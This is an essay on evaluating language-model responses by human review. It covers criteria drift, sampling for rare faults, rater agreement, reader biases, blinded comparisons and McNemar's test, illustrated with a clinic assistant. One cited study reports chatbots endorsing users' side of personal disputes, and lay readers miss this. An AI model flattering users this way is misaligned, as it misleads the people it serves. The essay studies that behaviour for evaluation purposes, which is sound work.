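The doctor changed her standard because of what she read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, having observed it while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's responses. Shreya Shankar led that research, so the later guidance is partly based on her own findings.

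Nine people who built products on language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers supplied 100 responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now old. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. Participants chose criteria, marked responses good or bad, and examined the checks that EvalGen produced. Although marking required criteria, participants had to mark responses to work out what their criteria were.

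Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad response, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed, they decided it was enough if most were. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that broke the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Several went back and changed earlier marks, but one twice gave a bad mark to a response that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous marks.

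Only two participants chose to mark some responses before setting any criteria, and both found it useful. One of them discovered rules that were not in the prompt. A participant who had started with criteria said afterwards that the program should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The study was small and short, and the task was new to the participants, so some of the drift may have come from people learning the task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the responses in front of them. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes. If they are right, a new model or prompt can change the criteria again, because it will produce different responses.

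A rubric, a written list of criteria for judging responses, will be incomplete if nobody reads any responses before writing it. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) calls skipping this step a common mistake. According to hamel.dev, readers can also become so absorbed in checking each item that they overlook problems outside the list. For example, a support assistant might follow company policy by passing every refund request to staff, and so satisfy a rubric based on that policy, but someone who reads the conversations might notice that customers find the process maddening.

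However, experts know some of their requirements in advance. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for three prompts in their field, then read three responses to each prompt and revised their lists. Criteria drifted here too, but the experts wrote many of their most exact criteria before they saw a response. One dietitian, for example, wanted the assistant to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar.

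After reading, all the groups tended to write criteria about features that were present in the responses. Readers who do this may miss something that every response leaves out. Reading can also lead people to lower a requirement rather than discover one. The participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have recognised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's errors. Getting used to errors hardly matters for names in tweets. But if a doctor first requires warning signs in every response, then reads 30 that lack them and decides that most responses are enough, the assistant becomes less safe.

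A sensible compromise is for the clinic's doctors to write down their few non-negotiable requirements before they start, and the rest of the rubric after reading a batch. They can record the reason for each later change and recode the earlier traces, so that the whole count uses one standard. Neither study tested this arrangement or measured whether people's final criteria were better than their initial ones.

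### Counting traces with several faults

The count for each failure category also depends on how the reader labels a trace that fits more than one. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examined 1,546 wrong answers that twelve models gave to mathematics problems. A language model looked for evidence of each kind of fault and found evidence of more than one kind in 50.1% of the failures. The classifier gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match.

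The order in which the categories were tested largely determined the result. One category was dropping or misusing part of the problem after identifying it, and another was starting correctly and then making an error that spread. Swapping the tests for these two categories changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures classed as dropping or misusing part of the problem ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

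If a reader records only the first fault in each trace, faults that usually come late in a conversation will look rarer than they are. For example, if the clinic's assistant fails to ask a child's age and then leaves out the warning signs, only the missing question is counted. Choosing the first fault is still less arbitrary than going by the order of a list, because it follows the order of events. Once the categories are stable, the doctor can mark every one that applies to each trace and report how often they occur together.

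Beesetty also found that the test itself caused some of the apparent faults. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem lacked an essential clause, so the models solved a different problem from the one in the answer key. Beesetty discovered this by going back to the individual items, which is worth doing before blaming the model when a failure category suddenly grows.

### Rare faults

Suppose a fault affects a proportion *p* of responses and someone reads *n* of them, chosen at random. Each response has a probability of 1 − *p* of being free of the fault, so the probability that all *n* are free of it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is whatever remains:

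$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a fault that affects one response in 50, *p* is 0.02. The chance of seeing it is 18% in ten responses, 45% in 30 and 64% in 50. A reader needs 149 responses for a 95% chance. An expert who reads 30 traces unaided will therefore miss such a fault more often than not. A reader who sees the fault only once may also take it for an accident instead of a category of failure. In 100 responses, the chance of seeing it at least once is 87%, but the chance of seeing it at least twice is only 60%.

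A participant in a case study by Gero and colleagues found such a fault while developing a prompt that gave feedback on journalism. At first she hesitated to look at many responses at once, but when the researchers' software let her view 50, she noticed that the prompt had failed once. She wanted to build the prompt into a web application, where an incorrect response would break later steps. If the true failure rate was one in 50, there was an 82% chance that ten responses would include no failures.

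With one failure in 50 responses, the standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to nearly 11%, so the true rate could be far from 2%. If people used her application 1,000 times a day, it could fail anywhere from once every two days to more than 100 times a day. She had good reason to investigate the failure, but she would have needed many more responses to estimate how often it happened.

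A batch with no faults also leaves room for doubt. To find how high the fault rate could plausibly be, set the chance of a clean batch to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean batch of 30 is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 10%, one of 100 with up to about 3%, and one of 300 with up to about 1%.

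These calculations assume that the responses are a random sample and that the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. They also apply only to the kind of response sampled. A reader who finds no faults in a hundred responses to one question about hay fever has learned little about how the assistant answers questions about chest pain.

Targeted reading can find a rare fault much faster than reading traces at random from the whole collection. Suppose the clinic has 2,000 traces, of which 200 concern children's medicines, and the assistant gives a wrong dose in 40 of those 200 and nowhere else. The fault affects 2% of all traces but 20% of the group. A doctor who suspects a problem with children's doses has about a 95% chance of finding it by reading 14 random traces from the group. The doctor would need to read 149 random traces from the whole collection to have the same chance.

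Because she chose the traces in which failure was most likely, her batch no longer represents the whole. If three of the 14 traces have the fault, she cannot report that the assistant fails 21% of the time. To estimate the overall rate, she also needs a random sample of the other 1,800 traces, and she has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of all traces. With the true rates of 20% and 0%, the overall rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0%, or 2%. Similarly, when an agent chooses traces because they resemble earlier failures, the extra cases help the doctor define a category, but a count that includes them will usually exaggerate how common that category is.

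### When to stop

Grounded theorists stop when new material no longer changes their categories, a point they call theoretical saturation. Husain and Shankar use the same rule. Their guidance on how many traces to review is not entirely consistent. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* starts with a pool of 100 traces and lets the agent pick out the most informative ones, so the expert need not read them all. *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, revised on the same date, recommends reviewing at least 100 and continuing for as long as the reviewer is learning. According to Strick van Linschoten, Husain told the course that 100 was just a "magic number" to get people started.

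Researchers who use the method stop at different points. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which looked for security faults in code written by agents, stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes. *Reading, Not Thinking* required 50 consecutive errors without a new code. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) formed its categories in a pilot analysis, refined them, and found that a full set of 150 cases needed no new ones.

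By the rule of three, if 100 random traces in a row reveal no new kind of fault, the share of traces with a fault not yet on the list is probably below about 3%. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because someone who keeps reading until 100 traces in a row show nothing new will sometimes stop by luck. It also does not hold if the traces come from a narrow part of the product's use. The clinic's doctor could reach saturation quickly on weekday questions about minor illnesses without learning what patients ask at three in the morning.

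Saturation lasts only while the product and its users stay much the same. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) advises teams to repeat the procedure after a new feature, a change of prompt or model, or a major repair, aiming to read at least 100 fresh traces each time. Cycles typically run two to four weeks. Between these larger reviews, it suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones such as very long conversations. A batch of that size will usually miss a new fault that affects one in 50 of the traces it is drawn from, but it has about a 90% chance or better of including one that affects one in five.

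## How far one reader's judgment can be relied on

The clinic's doctor changed her verdict on two traces when she reread all 40. The counts might also have been different if she had been tired, if she had known which model wrote the responses, or if a colleague had read the traces instead. Researchers have measured many of these effects, often by having several people judge the same texts and checking how much they agree.

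### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two of the clinic's doctors separately mark the same 100 responses as pass or fail. They both pass the same 70 and both fail the same 10. The first doctor passes 12 that the second fails, and the second passes 8 that the first fails. They agree on 80%, but because both pass most responses, they would often agree even if each handed out the same number of passes and fails at random.

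Cohen's kappa measures how much better they did than that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first doctor passes 82 responses and the second passes 78. If they assigned those passes at random, they would both pass 0.82 × 0.78, or about 64% of responses, and both fail 0.18 × 0.22, or about 4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

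Kappa depends on how common failures are. If both doctors had passed 40 responses, both had failed another 40, and each had failed 10 that the other passed, they would still agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. A low kappa can therefore partly reflect a batch with few failures. The disagreement is still a real problem in the clinic's case, because both doctors failed only 10 of the 30 responses that at least one of them failed. If the second doctor had worked alone, she would have sent the developers 22 failures, 12 of which the first doctor had passed.

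Real figures are close to these invented ones. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether chatbot responses met particular criteria. The physicians gave a pass 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every case had two readers, which was the median, kappa would be about 0.36. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the same benchmark, two physicians reached a kappa of 0.51 on 911 items, but their total scores for the same case still differed by an average of 0.235, almost a quarter of full marks.

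Agreement also varies with the task and the quality being judged. Physicians scoring diagnostic cases for *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) agreed 77% of the time on one set and 88% on another. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to questions that other doctors had asked. The physicians agreed between 74% and 77% of the time on each of the five qualities they rated. Despite these similar percentages, kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities, including accuracy, but only 0.09 for how easily a doctor could verify the answer, which means they agreed on that quality little more than chance would predict.

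### Tired readers and shifting standards

A reader can also label the same item differently the second time. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers and were shown 80 items again without warning. One annotator changed 19 of the 80 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%).

One of the two annotators also found more of the contrasts annoying in the second batch, which the annotator labelled on a different day. Among items from 2026 papers, the share rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but it was flat within each batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, which may have influenced the annotator. A shift like this could mislead a team choosing between candidate models. If the clinic's doctor read one candidate's responses on Monday and another's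 on Tuesday, a change in her strictness would look like a difference between the models. The team can avoid this by mixing the candidates' responses together before she reads them.

Long projects also bring fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. (The paper's version of kappa assumes every label is equally likely by chance, and would give the clinic's two doctors 0.60 instead of 0.38.) In the later batches, two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which suggests they were no longer considering each tweet separately.

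Agreement depended much more on when the students labelled a tweet than on how fast they worked. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Their biggest gain in speed came early, while agreement was still high, and they were no quicker on the tweets they disagreed about. The later batches took longer and coincided with university deadlines, so the lower agreement could reflect tiredness, a standard that changed between sessions, or both. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side, where they could easily compare notes.

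The responses a reader has just seen can affect how they judge the next one. An annotator rating the subjectivity of texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. This is one person's impression, but the paper also cites earlier studies that found order effects in ratings of product reviews and offensive language. Showing each reader the responses in a different random order keeps the effect from favoring the same responses every time, though it does not remove it.

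### Confident prose and first impressions

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five models, all now old, a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, then checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
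|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted about twice as many errors in the authoritative responses as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up, but their pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of responses. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased either. A doctor who knows the subject should do better than the crowdworkers, but she also has to decide which statements to check, and she is more likely to check a hesitant sentence than a confident one.

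A reader's first impression of one quality affects how they judge others. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

A checklist can also change the overall verdict. Some crowdworkers scored responses from 1 to 5 using their own standards, and others did so after checking for ten kinds of error. The listed errors influenced the second group's scores more. The first group slightly preferred Falcon 40B to MPT 30B (3.79 to 3.76), while the second preferred MPT (3.77 to 3.66). The gaps are small and may be due to chance, but a team choosing between two similar models could have decided differently depending on whether its readers filled in the checklist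 first.

Length and apparent thoroughness also impress readers. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), judges preferred factually wrong answers to short or ungrammatical ones. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense information and numerous references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible. Feng and colleagues recruited physicians to judge current models in their own specialties, and each of the four AI systems still won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Nobody varied the length while keeping the content the same, so the longer answers may really have been better.

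### Knowing which model wrote the response

A reader who expects one candidate to be better may rate it higher for that reason. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models for three tasks. A page shown beforehand described the model accurately, or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Before using the model, people who saw it presented as stronger rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who saw it presented as weaker. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close, even though the quality of the finished work depended only on the real model. Participants rated the model overall rather than its individual responses, so the effect on a careful reader could be smaller.

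Experiments with authorship labels on creative writing have produced mixed results. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose AI-written text 61.5% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, more often than when the labels were accurate. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between short stories labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. Neither experiment compared labels naming two different models, though most product teams are choosing between models.

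Hiding the systems' names takes almost no effort, so a team can do it without first knowing how large the effect is. Feng and colleagues removed the names, displayed all the answers in the same format and randomised which appeared first, but the physicians may still have recognised a familiar style. About half of them had accounts with OpenEvidence, a medical search tool and one of the four systems. Physicians with and without accounts both ranked it highest, but those with accounts favoured its answers more strongly.

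### What experts notice and what lay readers notice

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares how trained and untrained readers judged the same chatbot responses to people who had written about a personal problem. Two annotators from a university counselling programme judged 60 responses for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's version of events or moral judgment). Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing.

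The researchers then had 94 members of the public judge 90 responses, including those 60. Their consistency was 0.29, 0.27 and 0.08, on a related scale where 1 is also perfect. Even a majority vote among about three lay readers found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked. Lay readers also found responses written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friendly ones were more likely to take the writer's side. A clinic that asked patients to check for this fault would miss much of it, and adding more patients might not help if they all overlook the same thing.

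The difference also matters in law. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which lay people who did not know the source of the legal advice they read were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. Their willingness shows which advice persuaded them, but not whether it was legally sound.

Lay readers notice things that experts can miss. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated medical answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With Gemini, lay people tended to trust answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. The groups were too small to conclude much about either model, but the ChatGPT result is a reason to ask patients whether they understand a response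 that physicians have approved.

Dietitians and mathematics teachers also wrote different criteria from service users in the study by Szymanski and colleagues. For advice on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, one dietitian specified how to calculate a daily fluid target from body weight, while a person who had used a nutrition service wanted a basic explanation of the disease. Lay users generally asked for plain language, clear headings and food they could afford. Five language models given the same task mostly restated the prompt, for instance by requiring clear dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease. A team that used a language model to write its criteria could easily end up with a list that almost any fluent response would satisfy.

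### Error, unclear instructions and reasonable disagreement

When two doctors give different verdicts, one of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a sentence or not knowing that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. Training can fill gaps in knowledge, and practice with worked examples can teach readers where faults are easy to miss. Training does less to prevent lapses of attention, for which shorter sessions and a second reading are more promising.

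The doctors may also have understood the task differently. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to tell what someone means, from vague ones, which leave a central concept poorly defined. "Does the response give enough warning?" is vague until the clinic says which symptoms a response must mention. The task is ambiguous if the record omits the patient's age, because one doctor may imagine a toddler and the other a teenager. Training helps if it teaches both doctors a clear rule, but someone must first write the rule or add the missing information.

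Clear definitions can produce high agreement even on qualities that sound subjective. In a pilot described in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), four annotators with PhD-level expertise scored how specific students' study goals were, and their agreement exceeded 0.85. The rubric gave an example for each score: "Prepare for the tutorial" for 0, a goal that named the tutorial and included reading "all the materials" for 1, and a goal that named the tutorial and the five assigned articles for 2.

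Sometimes both verdicts are reasonable even when the readers are careful and the instructions are clear. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that the usual rating form conceals it by making readers choose one answer. They describe the marks that a team collects as

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

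where *θ*\* is the mix of opinions that readers would hold on careful reflection, *E* is the effect of lapses, and *F* is how readers choose when they find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose that 40% of doctors think a response should pass, 20% think it should fail, and 40% think either verdict is defensible. If nobody makes a mistake and a share *q* of the undecided doctors choose "pass", the pass rate is 0.4 + 0.4*q*. It will be 40% if they all err on the side of caution and 80% if they all give the response the benefit of the doubt, although their opinions are identical in both cases.

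Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting readers select every verdict they consider reasonable. The team can then see which responses the doctors find borderline and decide separately how to treat them. Forcing readers to choose one verdict can also lead a team to pick the wrong LLM judge for automatic grading. Training all the doctors to fail borderline responses would raise kappa, but they would only be following the same policy, and the underlying disagreement would remain. A clinic may have good reasons to want such a policy, and should record it as one.

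Borgohain and Mariathas looked for what caused the physicians to disagree in their judgments. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were practically unchanged (an odds ratio of 1.01). Physicians could still reasonably disagree about responses. They can be unsure of the best treatment and still agree that a response should mention that uncertainty, or agree on the treatment and differ over how much a missing warning matters. Adding context would probably help, but differences in context and wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

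Some physicians were stricter than others overall, but this accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their marks, so teaching everyone to be equally strict would not have made much difference. Excluding the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation came from how physicians judged particular cases. Each physician judged a case only once, so we cannot tell from the data how much of this was carelessness and how much was a settled difference of opinion.

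### One expert or several readers

Husain and Shankar recommend that the notes ideally be written by a "benevolent dictator", a single domain expert who decides what counts as a failure. Husain's reasons are that the team doesn't have to schedule meetings about every borderline response and the developers get one standard to work towards.

Several other researchers treat disagreement as useful information. In the study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, the students mostly disagreed about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and the researchers attribute many of these disagreements to the indirect way people express criticism in Setswana. A single annotator would have chosen one label and left no sign that the tweet was ambiguous. Similarly, if two doctors keep disagreeing about when to send a patient to hospital, the clinic needs to settle that question before the assistant answers it. Readers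 should still write notes when they agree, because evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* gave different explanations even for identical scores.

One expert is usually enough early on, when the responses contain obvious faults and the team can easily reverse a decision. The HealthBench physicians agreed far more about clearly good and clearly bad responses than about borderline ones, so a second opinion adds least at this stage. One reader can also be enough for comparing candidates. If she is strict with all of them, every score falls and the ranking may not change. But a preference that favours one candidate, such as a liking for long answers, can still distort the ranking.

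Several readers are worth having when a mistake could injure someone, when the product covers more fields than one expert knows, or when the team needs to report an actual failure rate. In the example of 100 responses, one doctor finds a failure rate of 18% and the other finds 22%. The rate is 10% if both doctors must judge a response a failure and 30% if either judgment is enough. For a fault that could kill a patient, the clinic should investigate all 30 responses. For a choice about tone of voice, one doctor's opinion and some comments from patients may be enough.

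Extra readers help most when they make different mistakes. If each of two doctors independently noticed 60% of dangerous responses, together they would notice 84%, since the chance that both miss one is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the same confident phrasing misleads both of them, the second doctor adds much less. Adding a pharmacist or a nurse may therefore catch more dangerous responses than adding another doctor with the same training.

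A team can combine the two approaches by giving one expert the final say and having a second person mark a random sample without seeing the expert's verdicts. If both mark the same 40 responses and agree on 32, the 95% confidence interval for their true agreement rate is about 65% to 90%, which is too wide to establish that the expert is reliable. The eight disagreements are still worth discussing one by one, because each could come from a slip, a badly worded criterion or a question the clinic has not yet decided.

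## How a fine-tuned model or prompt is chosen by reading

Once the clinic's doctors can apply a standard consistently, they can use it to choose between candidates. Suppose two remain, A and B, which use the same model with different standing instructions. The founder who printed a thousand responses made a similar choice by noting which ones worked for the product. A clinic comparing two candidates has to make sure that any difference in the marks comes from the candidates, not from the questions each one got or the reader's expectations.

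### Setting up the comparison

Both candidates should answer the same prompts. If A gets mostly questions about hay fever and B mostly questions about chest pain, B may fail more often even if it is the better candidate. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of responses from 13 models, made by at least 736 clinicians who did not know which model wrote each response. But the models were not all tested on the same cases, and those that could read images got more of the difficult cases, so the models' failure rates are not directly comparable.

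Someone other than the reader should prepare the batch. This colleague runs each prompt through both candidates with the same settings, replaces the candidates' names with codes, and shuffles which output appears on the left for each prompt. Nobody else sees the key until all the marks are in. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), the three people who rated the 50 pairs of texts also could not see automated scores or each other's judgments.

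It helps if one of the candidates is a baseline, such as the version already in use. For the TU Delft master's thesis *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) watched eight practitioners each spend about half an hour examining a model that summarised or simplified academic papers. Seven started with a baseline run. One of them expected to lower the temperature eventually but left it alone until there were results to compare with. Six described comparing runs to see what a new prompt, setting or model version had changed. Five liked to check that everything worked on a few examples before running the full set. None of the eight drew a conclusion from a single score or response.

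The sessions were short and the models were small. Participants used a toolkit that Beekman had designed, and its screen for comparing runs side by side may have encouraged the habit.

### Pass or fail, or a preference within each pair

The doctor can mark each response as pass or fail, or she can choose the better of the two candidates' responses to each prompt. Pass rates show how often each candidate is good enough to use, and she can sort the failed responses into categories. But a passing response can be barely adequate or excellent. If both candidates pass on 95% of prompts, her preferences may still show that one gives clearer advice.

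A preference between two responses does not show whether either is acceptable. Suppose both candidates tell the parent of a constipated child to try diluted fruit juice, without asking the child's age. The doctor prefers A's response because it is warmer and better organised, although the advice in both is unsafe for a young infant. If she records only her preference, the comparison counts as a win for A.

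People who compare two anonymous models on the public website Chatbot Arena can vote that "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million of the site's votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models that had not changed. About 17% were for "both are bad". Without that option, those voters would have had to pick a winner or call a tie.

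Clinicians' preferences also leave out much of what they think about safety. Elhassan and colleagues had 5,162 comparisons in which the same clinician gave both a preference and safety ratings. The clinician rated the preferred response less safe in only 4.0% of them, but no safer in 46.0%. Both responses may have been perfectly safe in many of those cases, so the clinicians were not necessarily overlooking danger.

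Preferences do have an advantage when a team compares results over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became stricter, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote. But during 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner stayed flat. So a clinic should not compare a pass rate from the spring with one from the autumn. Instead, the doctor can mark some of the old version's responses again, mixed in with the new ones.

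Seeing two responses together can change how people score each one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the scores annotators gave to responses one at a time were inconsistent with those they gave in pairs in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that people focus on different qualities when they can see another response. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a related weakness in LLM judges, whose choices within pairs were swayed by distracting features more than their separate scores were.

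A team can collect both kinds of judgment in one reading. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its model of that name, describes annotators who score each of two responses from 1 to 5, can label common faults, and then state a preference. The clinic's doctor could likewise pass or fail each response before choosing between them. She would then have a record of every prompt on which the preferred response was unacceptable.

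### Whether the difference could be chance

Suppose the doctor marks both candidates' responses to 1,000 prompts. A passes on 780 and B on 750.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 690 | 90 | 780 |
| A fails | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

On 850 prompts the candidates did equally well or equally badly, so only the other 150 can separate them. If A and B were equally good, each of those 150 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

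$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-60)^2}{150} = 6$$

Here *b* is the number of prompts on which only A passes and *c* the number on which only B passes. If the candidates were equally good, a result of 6 or more would occur about 1.4% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.014). A is therefore probably better, but the 95% confidence interval for its lead is about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

Using the same prompts makes the test more sensitive. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, *p* would be about 0.11, and the doctor could not have ruled out chance. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the standard formula for separate sets typically required more than twice as many prompts as the paired test.

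If the doctor had read only 100 prompts and found the same proportions, A would have won nine of the 15 prompts that separated the candidates, and B the other six. McNemar's statistic would be 0.6, with a *p* of about 0.44. A fair coin tossed 15 times splits at least that unevenly about 61% of the time. McNemar's formula is only approximate for such small counts, but the mid-*p* version gives almost the same *p*, 0.45. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the mid-*p* version performs well.

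Kotawala also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% threshold:

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The gap *δ* is 0.03 here. If the candidates disagree on 15% of prompts, *σ*², the variance of the difference between their results on a prompt, is 0.15 − 0.03², or about 0.149. That makes *N* about 1,300. With 1,000 prompts the chance of detecting the gap is about 69%, and with 100 it is about 12%. At the same rate of disagreement, a batch of 100 can reliably detect only a gap of ten points or more. These figures also assume that the prompts are separate questions, because fifty questions in twenty wordings each would contain much less information than 1,000 different ones.

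If a team reads two candidates' outputs for 100 prompts and finds them close in quality, one candidate may still be better. The team can read more outputs or choose on other grounds, such as price or the kinds of failure it found.

### When the higher total is the wrong choice

A passed on more prompts than B, but its failures may be worse. Suppose the doctor sorts the failed responses by their most serious fault:

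| Most serious fault | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 180 | 200 |
| No warning signs | 36 | 50 |
| Dangerous dose | 4 | 0 |
| Total failures | 220 | 250 |

The clinic could choose by worst failure. Its doctors would list in advance the faults no patient should be exposed to, reject any candidate that shows one, and pick the remaining candidate with the highest pass rate, which would be B. If none remain, the clinic has to repair a candidate or postpone the launch.

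Under this rule, the choice can depend on a handful of responses. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so four dangerous doses from A and none from B is weak evidence that B is safer. By the rule of three, B could still give a dangerous dose about three times in 1,000. The doctor should read both candidates' responses to many more questions about doses before trusting either. She should also read the same number from each, because she is more likely to find a rare fault in the candidate whose responses she reads more of.

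The clinic could instead choose by the cost of failure. It gives each fault a cost, multiplies that by the number of times the fault occurred, and adds up the results. If a missing detail costs 1, missing warning signs cost 10 and a dangerous dose costs *c*, the totals are:

$$\text{A: } 180 + 36\times 10 + 4c = 540 + 4c \qquad \text{B: } 200 + 50\times 10 = 700$$

B is the better choice if *c* is more than 40. The doctors don't need to agree on an exact value for *c*, only on whether a dangerous dose is more than 40 times as bad as a missing detail. The threshold is uncertain because a count of four is compatible with a true rate of about one to ten in 1,000. If the other figures are held fixed, the threshold could be between about 16 and 150.

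Adding up penalties for faults lets many small improvements make up for a rare serious fault. That may be reasonable for a shop's product descriptions, but a clinic would probably want to reject any candidate with intolerable faults first, then use the penalties to choose among the rest.

A single total can hide how often a model fails and in which fields. In the ranking by Elhassan and colleagues, the model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that gap may be due to differences in the cases they were given, but nobody looking only at the preference ranking would have known to investigate it. Failure rates also varied by field. Across all the models, 38.2% of responses about pathology were harmful or inaccurate, compared with 3.6% of those about reproductive health.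 A clinic should therefore count failures separately for the subjects its patients ask about most.

A team also has to decide how much weight to give a reader who feels uneasy about a model's outputs when the concern fits no category. OpenAI had to make this decision before it launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### What experts' votes and comments add

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), Microsoft researchers Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal collected votes and written comments on a much larger scale. They asked 411 finance professionals to compare three unnamed models' responses to 520 questions about companies. For each question, a participant took less than five minutes to choose the best response for content, for format and overall, and to write what was good about it and what would improve it.

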